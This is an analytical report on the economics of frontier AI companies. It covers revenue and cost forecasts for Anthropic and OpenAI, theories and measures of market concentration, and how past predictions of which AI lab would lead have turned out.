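Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. The increase alone was larger than the combined revenue of the three companies in the AI Digest question, and nobody extrapolating from 2025 would have expected it.

Extrapolating from the first five months of 2026 would have worked just as badly. Another fivefold increase in the next five months would have taken Anthropic's run rate to about $245 billion by the end of October, three times the actual $81 billion. Growth also slowed unevenly. The run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It grew to only about $71 billion over the next two months, then rose 14% in October.

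Anthropic's prospectus contains no revenue forecast, only a warning that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Cape Fear Advisors tried to derive a forecast from the first version of the prospectus. It estimated revenue for the next year at about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued, and about $193 billion using the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the accounts. The lower estimate, published on October 29, soon looked too cautious. Anthropic's run rate was already $81 billion two days later, so revenue would have to almost stop growing for the estimate to be right.

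### Do the errors run in one direction?

Most published forecasts of AI revenue have been too low, including a 2023 prediction that OpenAI was unlikely to reach $1 billion of revenue in 2024. OpenAI's internal targets for 2026 are the main exception.

| Forecast | Expected | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: three companies' run rate, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
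| Cotra: the same | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 44% too low |
| OpenAI in September 2024: its revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion | 11% too low |
| OpenAI in spring 2025: its revenue in 2025 | $12.7 billion | $13.07 billion | 3% too low |
| FutureSearch in May 2025: OpenAI's run rate, mid-2027 | $39 billion | $50 billion in November 2026 | Too low unless revenue falls |
| Cotra: three companies' run rate, December 2026 | $110 billion | About $131 billion without xAI | Probably too low |
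| OpenAI: monthly targets in early 2026 | Not public | Missed | Too high |
| OpenAI: internal projections for late 2026 | Not public | Nearly 20% below projection | Too high |

The six forecasts that were too low are weaker evidence of a general bias than six independent errors would be, because they all concern the same few companies during one boom. People also tend to forecast the revenue of companies that are already succeeding. A survey about companies like Builder.ai, whose sales were about a quarter of what it had told investors, might have produced forecasts that were too high.

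Widening a forecast's range is a safer way to correct for past errors than raising its median. The AI Digest median was too low by a factor of almost two, but doubling FutureSearch's current median would put OpenAI's revenue at $190 billion by mid-2027. To reach that, its revenue would have to almost quadruple in seven months, after two months without growth.

### Forecasts of costs

OpenAI's losses have been larger than it projected, even though its revenue has been higher than expected. It projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, excluding stock-based compensation. On roughly the same basis, it lost $6.95 billion in the first quarter, according to FutureSearch, and $10.9 billion in the third. Losses in those two quarters alone exceed its full-year projection by almost $4 billion.

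An older projection has been no more accurate. In 2025 FutureSearch reported that OpenAI expected to lose $44 billion in total before making a profit in 2029, but its operating losses for 2025 and for the second and third quarters of 2026 already add up to $46.7 billion. The projection may have left out some costs, such as pay in shares, but it also covered more years.

OpenAI's losses widened during 2026 even though its costs grew slightly more slowly than its revenue. Excluding pay in shares, its costs rose 65%, from about $12.7 billion in the first quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, while its revenue rose 75%. Because costs started from a much higher level, they increased by $8.2 billion between those quarters, compared with $4.3 billion for revenue.

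Forecasts of cash use are harder to judge. FutureSearch calculated that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March would last eight to nine years at a loss of $14 billion a year, but only about two at the $64 billion net loss it now forecasts for 2026. Much of the larger loss uses no cash, however. OpenAI reportedly burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, a pace of about $15 billion a year, compared with the roughly $27 billion it had planned for 2026. If the quarterly figure is right, which Zitron disputes, OpenAI was burning less cash than planned while its losses were larger than planned.

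Errors in forecasting revenue and costs are also connected, because a developer that underestimates demand has to buy more computing capacity at short notice, which is expensive. Anthropic's operating expenses rose 65%, from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, while its revenue grew 47%. Nolan reported that the company attributed its return to an operating loss mainly to computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. The increase in expenses also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

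A forecaster who underestimates revenue will often underestimate costs as well, and the two errors partly cancel out in the burn rate. HSBC and OpenAI, for example, expected almost the same total cash burn through 2030 despite very different revenue forecasts.

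## What does economics predict about the number of leading AI companies?

An AI developer can survive only if its revenue eventually covers its costs, including training, so the market can support fewer developers when training is expensive relative to what customers spend. Most economic theories of this balance suggest that a handful of companies will dominate AI. By one estimate, however, the market became much less concentrated between 2023 and 2026.

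### The advantages of size

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes the most detailed case that the AI industry will be concentrated in a few companies. The argument starts with the cost of training a model, which a developer pays once, regardless of how many customers it has. Answering each customer's questions costs far less. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a model that lasts a year, and serving a customer costs $50. A developer with 100 million customers then has costs of $150 per customer, while one with 10 million has costs of $1,050. The larger developer can make a profit at prices that would make the smaller one lose money.

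One model can also write computer code, edit documents and plan holidays, so a developer can spread its training cost over many industries.

Training costs rise because models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models grew 3.09-fold a year over about 15 years. Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in computing to train in 2023. At the same rate of growth, the computing to train a frontier model would cost more than $1 trillion in 2031. Growth has to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy forever.

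As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They think it helps explain the 2024 deals in which Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost important staff to larger companies. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

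Large developers have other advantages. Google and Meta can train on data from their own services, while 79% of American news sites block OpenAI's software for collecting text. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them. Conversations with users also provide training data, although Korinek and Vipra don't consider them the main source of improvement. A smaller rival can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

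An AI developer with the best internal model can use it to write code for the next one, and so may pull further ahead. This loop could produce a monopoly even in a market large enough for several companies, unless further progress becomes harder too quickly.

### Why leads have been short

Korinek and Vipra revised their paper because the market changed so fast. When they circulated the first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that placed above the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' comparisons of answers. The top model in that ranking had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

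Korinek and Vipra (2024) also came to word their conclusion more cautiously. In April 2024, they wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". In November, they wrote only that economies of scale "may create" such a tendency.

A follower can learn from the leader's published methods, avoid some of its failed experiments, and find a cheaper design. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at $5.4 million, compared with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, so they understate what a newcomer must spend.

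Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what other developers can charge. Prices have fallen from $60 per million tokens (word fragments) for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in 2025.

Low prices help customers, but they don't necessarily help small developers, and a price war can reduce the number of companies that survive. If several models are almost interchangeable, their developers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought prices in 2024 were close to that point.

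Some customers can switch between AI developers more easily than others. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes software that sends each request to whichever model suits it, so that a business can buy from several developers at once. But a business that has built its product around one model's features may have to rebuild much of it to switch. Developers that sell access to their models also compete with their customers, for example in coding tools, and may give those customers slower service or keep the best model for selected partners.

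Governments may support a national developer that the market would not. Most of the public money that Korinek and Vipra describe goes to chips: more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union, and $47.5 billion in China's latest state fund. More chip factories would help new developers only indirectly, by making computing power easier to get.

### Why a larger market may not support more companies

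A market ten times as large as another often doesn't have room for more companies. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). His explanation depends on sunk costs, which a company can't recover if it leaves the market.

Suppose customers spend a total of S, and N equal companies compete by choosing how much to produce. In a simple version of this model, each company earns S/N² before paying the sunk cost of entry, σ. New companies enter until those earnings only just cover the cost:

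S/N² = σ, so N = √(S/σ)

If customers spend $10 billion and entry costs $100 million, the market supports 10 companies. If spending grows to $1 trillion and entry still costs $100 million, the market supports 100.

But companies can choose to spend more than the minimum. A soft-drink maker can buy more advertising, and an AI developer can train a larger model. Winning customers this way is worth more in a larger market. If spending per company also grows 100-fold, to $10 billion, the trillion-dollar market still supports only 10 companies.

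Sutton called costs of this kind endogenous because competition between the companies determines them, whereas the cost of the smallest efficient factory is exogenous because it depends on technology. When endogenous costs are important, concentration can't fall below a certain level, however large the market becomes. Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink markets in six countries, where advertising was the main endogenous cost.

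Research-based industries fit the theory less well. *Technological concentrations* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Sutton's later book on technology, praised the book but noted the difficulty of matching neat theories with messy evidence. Heavy research spending concentrates an industry only if a better product takes customers from most other products. If customers need very different things, many specialists can survive.

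Frontier AI fits the conditions for high concentration well. Developers choose how much to spend on training, they have spent more as the market has grown, and a better general-purpose model can attract almost any customer. The theory therefore implies that hundreds of equally large frontier developers are very unlikely. It doesn't predict whether there will be two or eight, because it sets only a minimum level of concentration.

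The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. If training costs grew at their earlier rate of 3.09-fold, the formula implies that the market had room for about 25% more developers at the end of the year than at the start. This result is very rough, because the cost estimate is older and leaves out trial runs. The formula also counts only companies that cover their costs, which OpenAI does not. Investors may be keeping more developers in business than customers' spending would support.

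### How to measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Suppose four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so the company with 40% of sales contributes more than half the total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3. If the largest company bought the smallest, the HHI would rise to 3,800.

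Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous threshold, set in 2010, was 2,500. Du's latest estimate for the AI market is 2,086, so Du's description of it as "moderately concentrated" is correct only under the old threshold.

The table compares Du's estimates with those from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*.

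| Source | What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Estimated market shares | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Du | Estimated market shares | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu | Use of models through one platform | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models released, by country | January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
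| Akimitsu | Revenue from cloud computing | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Cen and colleagues | Reported business ties involving AI models | 2022–2026 | 360 | 28 |

### Why the measurements disagree

The fall from 4,558 to 2,086 in Du's estimates comes mostly from the drop in OpenAI's estimated share from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The direction of the change is believable because so many developers had caught up with GPT-4. The exact figures are much less reliable because Du had no data on each company's sales and estimated the shares indirectly.

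Akimitsu's usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19% of usage, and no other reached 16%. But people choose OpenRouter partly because they want to switch between models. The data also leave out use of the ChatGPT app and purchases that businesses make directly from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, which is unlikely to be true of the whole market.

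Usage can also be evenly spread when revenue is not. Suppose five developers each process 20% of all tokens, but one of them charges ten times as much per token as the others. The HHI is 2,000 when measured by usage but about 5,300 when measured by revenue, because the expensive developer earns 71% of the revenue. Advanced models often do cost at least ten times as much as cheap ones.

Nobody has published a reliable HHI based on revenue, but figures for the third quarter of 2026 allow a rough estimate. Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. For the HHI to be below 1,800, the other sellers would have needed combined sales of more than $19 billion that quarter, even if each were tiny. The estimate can't be more precise because Google builds AI into products such as Gmail, which makes its share hard to measure, and because Anthropic and OpenAI count partner sales differently.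 The market may well be highly concentrated by revenue, even though the OpenRouter data suggest the opposite.

The result also depends on which companies are counted together. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 ChatGPT received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products 30%, and Google 7%. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. The three shares contribute about 2,470 to the HHI if Microsoft and OpenAI count separately, and about 4,810 if they count as one company.

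Akimitsu's lowest figure, about 490, is based on each company's share of model releases. A model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT, and a company can increase its share by splitting one model into several versions. The figure shows that many organisations can build advanced models, but it doesn't show whether many can earn enough from them to survive.

The same releases look very different when grouped by country. Of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 data, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, which puts the HHI above 4,000. The 2026 figure of 5,539 is much less reliable because it covers only 23 models, so a single release can change it by more than 300 points. Country figures help show how much power the Chinese and American governments have over the industry, but they are a poor measure of competition because American developers compete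 fiercely with one another.

Cen and colleagues count partnerships, investments and supply deals that appear in public documents. They give a small partnership the same weight as a multibillion-dollar investment, and they expect that revenue shares would show more concentration. They conclude that concentration is rising, because the best-connected tenth of organisations has a growing share of all ties. But concentration has fallen by their HHI, which is now equivalent to a larger number of equal-sized organisations than before.

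Computing power is more concentrated further up the supply chain. The cloud market is moderately concentrated, with an HHI of 1,410, although Akimitsu had to use revenue instead of computing capacity to calculate it. But one company sells about 86% of AI chips, which puts that market's HHI at roughly 7,400 or more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so even a market with many AI developers can depend on a single supplier.

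### How the American car industry lost most of its companies

Many industries gain producers for years, then lose most of them in what economists call a shakeout. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traces the best-known example, the American car industry, from its start in 1895. Falling concentration in AI since 2023 therefore doesn't refute the theories that predict few companies.

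| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1895–1900 | 69 companies entered |
| 1907 | Entry peaked at 82 companies in one year |
| 1909 | The number of producers peaked at 272 |
| 1910 | More companies left than entered |
| 1911–1922 | About 15 companies entered per year |
| 1923–1966 | Only 15 companies entered in 44 years |
| 1941 | 9 producers remained |

The number of American carmakers fell by about 10% a year between 1909 and 1941, even though far more people were buying cars. Ford and General Motors made 38% of American cars in 1911 and over 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler made over 80%.

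Klepper explained the shakeout by the value of research to companies of different sizes. Suppose a carmaker can spend $100,000 to find a way of making each car $10 cheaper. A company that makes 50,000 cars saves $500,000, so the research is well worth doing. A company that makes 2,000 cars saves $20,000 and would lose money on it. In the model, a company's profit in each period is:

Profit = [p − c + a·g(r)] × q − r − m

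Here p is the price of a car, c the basic cost of making one, and q the number the company makes. The company spends r on research, which lowers its cost per car by a·g(r), where a measures how good it is at research. The last term, m, is the cost of expanding.

Every company copies the best improvement one period later, so costs and prices fall across the industry. But by then, large companies have already moved on to the next improvement. Eventually the price is so low that a newcomer, which has to start small, can't make a profit even if it is excellent at research. New companies stop entering, the smaller and less capable producers gradually leave, and the survivors grow.

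Much of this applies to AI. A method that halves the cost of answering a question is worth most to the developer that answers the most questions. Klepper also found that the origins of new companies mattered. In his account, the early leaders in television already made radios, much as Google had an older business before AI. In the car industry, the most successful producers tended to give rise to strong new ones founded by their former employees, and Anthropic was similarly founded by former OpenAI employees.

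Copying would not prevent a shakeout in this model, because Klepper assumed that rivals copy every improvement for free. Copying would remove the leaders' advantage only if it were almost immediate. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that Klepper's companies keep their old customers and find it expensive to grow quickly. xAI's rise in the rankings, and DeepSeek's in Du's estimates, were much faster than one would expect from the model.

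### Could anyone have predicted the timing?

More new carmakers entered the market in 1907 than in any earlier year, and demand was growing strongly. The number of producers began to fall two years later, though it rose again between 1919 and 1921. Sales kept growing while companies disappeared, so sales figures would not have helped an observer predict the decline.

Economists still disagree about what sets off a shakeout, so they would also disagree about which warning signs to watch for. AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* summarises Klepper's explanation and two others. In one, the industry settles on a standard design, after which companies compete mainly on production cost. In the other, most companies fail to master a major invention.

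In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994) apply the last explanation to American tyre makers, attributing the industry's shakeout in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine that appeared in 1916. Even someone who recognised the machine's importance at once would have had to guess how many years later the shakeout would come.

Current data on AI could easily give a false sign of a shakeout. Akimitsu's sample contains 168 frontier models for 2024, 164 for 2025 and only 23 for the first seven months of 2026. Databases often add models late, and Akimitsu treats the 2026 count as provisional. A count of companies that started or stopped training frontier models would be better evidence, though someone would still have to decide how to count cases like Inflection, which lost most of its staff, and xAI, which became part of SpaceX.

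Klepper's model can't predict when the number of companies will peak, because its periods have no fixed length. The number of carmakers peaked 14 years after the industry began, but there is no reason to think that AI will develop at the same speed. If it did, and the market for large language models began when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, the peak would come in 2034. The theories do support a forecast that few frontier developers will be left if training costs keep rising as fast as revenue and a better model keeps taking customers from all the others.

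These models are no better at predicting which companies will survive. Entering early is an advantage in Klepper's model, but the 69 companies that had entered the American car industry by 1900 did not include Ford, Buick, Cadillac or Olds.

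## How have predictions about which AI companies would lead turned out?

Economic theory suggests that few frontier developers will remain, but it can't predict which ones. Engineers, investors and traders have been trying to do so since 2023. Some expected the leader at the time to stay in front, and others expected low-cost rivals to overtake all the leaders. So far, a small group of companies has stayed ahead, though their order has changed repeatedly.

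### Two predictions from 2023

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Meta's LLaMA model had recently leaked, and outsiders were adapting it for a few hundred dollars. Sernau thought these free models would overtake both companies. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the full text in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

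Sernau's central claim, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting technical lead, has held up well. By late 2024, many developers had built models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

The commercial predictions did worse. Sernau wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good, and that the best free ones were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026). If free models never caught up with the best paid ones, Sernau's condition was not met, but Sernau was then wrong about how good the free models were.

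Sernau was also wrong to call Meta the "one clear winner" on the grounds that so many people were improving its model for free. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, and Chinese companies released better open-weight models (Toews, 2025, *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*). The memo's boldest prediction, that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance, can't be scored because it has no deadline.

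Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the opposite prediction in India that June. Asked about local companies building foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), he said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us", according to DailyAI. He added that they should try anyway, and said he believed both things.

If Altman meant any competitor, the prediction was wrong, as xAI's quick rise showed. But xAI had billions of dollars, and Storyboard18 reported that his remark was about small teams with limited budgets. In February 2025 Altman said the remark had been taken out of context and that staying at the frontier was still expensive. The narrower prediction about small teams can't be judged right or wrong, because it had no deadline and didn't define "compete". DeepSeek is the closest thing to a counterexample, though its model cost more than the commonly cited figure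 suggests.

### The State of AI Report's graded forecasts

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, makes about ten forecasts for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so there is no fair way to calculate a Brier score. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how bold the forecasts were.

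Most of them concern research, policy or entertainment. These nine bear most directly on industry structure:

| Published | Forecast for the next 12 months | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A large company closes its AI lab | Partial |
| 2020 | Nvidia does not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Hit |
| 2021 | Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of research | Miss |
| 2021 | A large company buys one of five named AI chip start-ups | Miss |
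| 2022 | A prominent chip start-up closes or sells for under half its valuation | Miss |
| 2022 | A technology giant invests over $1 billion in an AI developer | Hit |
| 2024 | An open model beats OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests | Hit |
| 2024 | Nvidia's challengers make no meaningful dent in its position | Hit |
| 2025 | A Chinese developer overtakes American ones on a major leaderboard | Hit |

Two of the five correct forecasts, both about Nvidia, were that little would change. The o1 forecast was harder. OpenAI had only recently released that model, and DeepSeek reported better results for R1 on several tests within three months of the forecast, according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*.

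The Anthropic forecast's grade was fair, because the company had published nothing at the required level by October 2022. But four years later, Anthropic had the highest revenue of any specialist AI developer. The forecasters picked the right company but were badly wrong about the timing, as with the Barron's list of dot-coms.

The forecasters grade their own predictions, and some of their decisions are generous. The 2025 forecast counts as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard, though not on the overall one. When the 2024 edition graded a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a specialist chip company, it broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and recorded a hit.

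Other forecasts were even vaguer. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* named five "finalists" (OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI) and predicted a "contested pecking order", which would fit almost any outcome. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, predicted that by the end of 2025 people would broadly consider Google the leader. That was probably right, since Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes Google as "the AI lab to beat" after OpenAI's lead faded in autumn 2025, but the forecast didn't specify whose opinion counted.

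### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's run-rate revenue was more than five times Anthropic's. Anthropic's reached $1.4 billion early in 2025, about what OpenAI's had been in November 2023, according to Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo (2025).

Anthropic didn't expect to catch up with OpenAI soon. It forecast 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its main scenario and $34.5 billion in its optimistic one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025). OpenAI expected $12.7 billion in 2025 alone. But Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as its optimistic forecast for all of 2027.

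Investors didn't predict any better. The table shows each company's run rate and its latest valuation at the time. The valuations come mainly from Sacra, which tracks private companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026).

| | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's valuation | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $4 billion | $10 billion | $61.5 billion | $300 billion |
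| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion | $183 billion | $500 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | $25 billion | $380 billion | $852 billion |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | $965 billion | $852 billion |

In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at about 44 times its run rate. That spring, they valued OpenAI at about 38 times the $8 billion run rate it reached in May. The small difference suggests investors expected Anthropic to grow a little faster, but not to pass OpenAI within 13 months.

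By mid-2025, both companies' revenue projections looked reachable, though they "might have sounded crazy" six months earlier, according to The Information (2025). The Information also reported that Anthropic's projections from December 2025 put its run rate at $28 billion to $32 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic passed the lower figure in April 2026.

#### Extrapolating the two growth rates

Epoch AI made the best public forecast of the reversal by extending each company's past growth. Since first reaching $1 billion, Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If A and O are the two companies' revenues, and a and b are the factors by which they grow each year, Anthropic catches up after:

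Years to crossover = ln(O/A) / ln(a/b)

With the run rates at the end of 2025, the formula gives ln(20/9) / ln(10/3.4), or 0.74 years, which points to late September 2026. Epoch AI used the whole series instead of only the latest figures and got August 2026, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic itself planned to grow at most fourfold and OpenAI about 2.2-fold. With those rates, the formula gives spring 2027.

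Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed since July 2025, a slowdown that would have delayed the crossover to December. Instead, growth accelerated, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, four months before Epoch AI's central estimate of August but well inside its range. SaaStr (2026) mistook that central estimate for the early end of the range when it wrote that even the most optimistic analysts had expected August.

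The date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI depends on how the companies count sales through cloud partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That would have left Anthropic with at least $27 billion in April, still ahead of OpenAI. Converting OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's method makes a bigger difference. In September, it reportedly raised OpenAI's run rate from $50 billion to $70 billion, compared with about $71 billion for Anthropic. If the same 40% increase applied in April, OpenAI's run rate was $35 billion by that method, and Anthropic did not pass it until about May, when Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by either method, but by Anthropic's method the two were almost level again by September.

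#### When traders changed their minds

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that Anthropic's valuation would pass OpenAI's during 2026 at 38% on March 7 (Manifold's *Will Anthropic surpass OpenAI valuation in 2026?*), 60% on April 19 and 80% on May 9. Anthropic passed OpenAI in late May, when it raised money at a $965 billion valuation. Counting that outcome as 1, the forecasts' squared errors were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.04.

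Much of the rise probably came from Anthropic's announcement in early April that its run rate had passed $30 billion. One trader who had bet against Anthropic blamed a rival who was good at extrapolating exponential growth. Martin Peers argued that month, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, that investors were wrong to value OpenAI above Anthropic. The announcement came about seven weeks before Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's.

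Private valuations change only when a company raises money, so traders in the contract had to predict which company would hold a funding round next as well as what investors thought of each company. An automated trader sold its bet on Anthropic at 65% because it estimated that a large enough round was unlikely before the end of the year.

### Betting on the top-ranked model

Prediction markets on which company has the best model attract far more money than those on bankruptcies. They settle by the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Each model gets a rating like a chess player's, and the chance that model A beats model B is:

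P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Here A and B are the two models' ratings. At the start of March 2026, Google's best model was four points behind Anthropic's, so users would have preferred Google's answer about 49.4% of the time. A contract can therefore pay out on a difference in quality that hardly any user would notice.

Polymarket pays people who bet on the company in first place on the leaderboard at noon on the last day of the month. Kalshi pays people who bet on the specific model in first place, and it checks two hours earlier. In July, September and October 2026, every model listed on Kalshi lost, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), because Kalshi doesn't list every model that might win. Both use the version of the leaderboard that doesn't correct for formatting and length, so a model can gain votes by giving longer answers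 with more bullet points.

The table collects prices from several dates. The early prices come from two Manifold markets, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), which also recorded Polymarket's prices in January 2025, and *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*. The rest come from Polymarket.

| Date of price | Deadline | Favourite | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
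| Early January 2025 | End of 2025 | Google, 36% | Google |
| May 2025 | End of 2025 | Google, 47% | Google |
| August 2025 | End of 2025 | Google, 44% | Google |
| Mid-August 2025 | End of August | OpenAI, 73% | Google |
| January 12, 2026 | End of March | Google, 79% | Anthropic |
| Start of March 2026 | End of March | Anthropic, 54% | Anthropic |
| May 17, 2026 | End of June | Anthropic, 70% | Anthropic |
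| June 14, 2026 | End of July | Anthropic, 84% | Anthropic |
| June 14, 2026 | End of 2026 | Anthropic, 67% | Open |

The favourite won six of the eight settled contracts. As yes-or-no forecasts about the favourite, the eight prices have a Brier score of 0.31, which is worse than always answering 50%. But the sample is tiny, and the first three rows share one outcome.

Traders barely anticipated the most important change, Anthropic's move into first place. On January 12, Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* put Anthropic's chance at 3.6%, behind Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, and it was in first place a day later, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026). By the start of March, traders had made Anthropic the favourite. They had overestimated OpenAI in August 2025, when its price briefly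 reached 73% before Google finished the month in first place.

Some people at Anthropic must have known in January that a new model was coming. The Information reported that AI companies were trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Such bets would be unfair to other traders but would make prices more accurate. If anyone at Anthropic made such bets, the bets had little effect, since people had traded only about $22,000 on Anthropic's March contract by January 12.

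Market prices were more useful when the leader didn't change. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and its July contract both strongly favoured Anthropic six to seven weeks ahead, and Anthropic won both, though anyone would have guessed the same from the leaderboard at the time. Longer-range forecasts were based on less trading. The 67% in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* came from a market with $11,618 of trading. Google has since retaken first place, and its three best models were at the top of the leaderboard on November 24.

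### Who leads depends on the measure

A company can top the leaderboard without earning the most money. Orrery records that xAI ranked first at the end of February 2025. OpenAI earned far more at the time. Google ranked first in late 2025, when OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic, and again in October 2026, after Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's.

Other measures of business success agree more closely with revenue. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses using the expense-management service Ramp paid for Anthropic's products in April 2026, and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's. It was the first month Anthropic was ahead. Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses, but the timing matches the reversal in run rates.

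Public leaderboards also can't rank models that only their developers can use. In early 2026, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that developers had the best coding models only about a month before customers did, and one of the project's researchers agreed. Weeks later, a leak revealed Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was testing with selected partners and had not scheduled for release. The company with the best public model may therefore not have the best internal one, and outsiders can't settle a bet about which company does.

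FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* made a prediction that is hard to score. Early in the year, it ranked five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research. Google had the best average rank, at 2.0, compared with 2.6 for Anthropic and 2.8 for OpenAI. But FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automation, and predicted that Anthropic would lead in AI "broadly construed" at the end of 2026. That is less than four weeks away. Google is top of Arena and Anthropic is ahead in revenue, so people could argue either that the prediction was right or that it was wrong.

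### The single leader in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast that the leading AI company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The scenario calls this company OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, said it had invented the company to avoid singling out a real one.

AI 2027's forecast of the gap between the leading American AI company and its rivals was wrong for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the actual lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that even this estimate assumed too much, because different companies were ahead in different areas, and asked which company was supposed to be leading. The published grading doesn't name a leader.

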